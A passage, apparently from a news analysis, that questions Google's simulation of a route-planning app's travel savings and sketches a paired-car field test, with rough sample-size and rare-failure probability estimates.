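The simulation used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier. Google expects savings to grow as congestion returns, which is plausible because drivers gain little by leaving a clear freeway. But the company was assessing its own product, in one city with a regular grid of streets. A simulation is also unlikely to reveal the worst errors, because it only includes hazards such as muddy roads and collapsed bridges if someone programs them in.

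A convincing independent test would send out pairs of cars at the same moment, one following the app and the other taking the usual route. If the difference in travel time varied by about 5 minutes between pairs, around 50 pairs would give a good chance of detecting an average saving of 2 minutes. Detecting rare disasters would take a far larger test. If one detour in 1,000 led to an impassable road, 50 trips would have only a 5 percent chance of including one.
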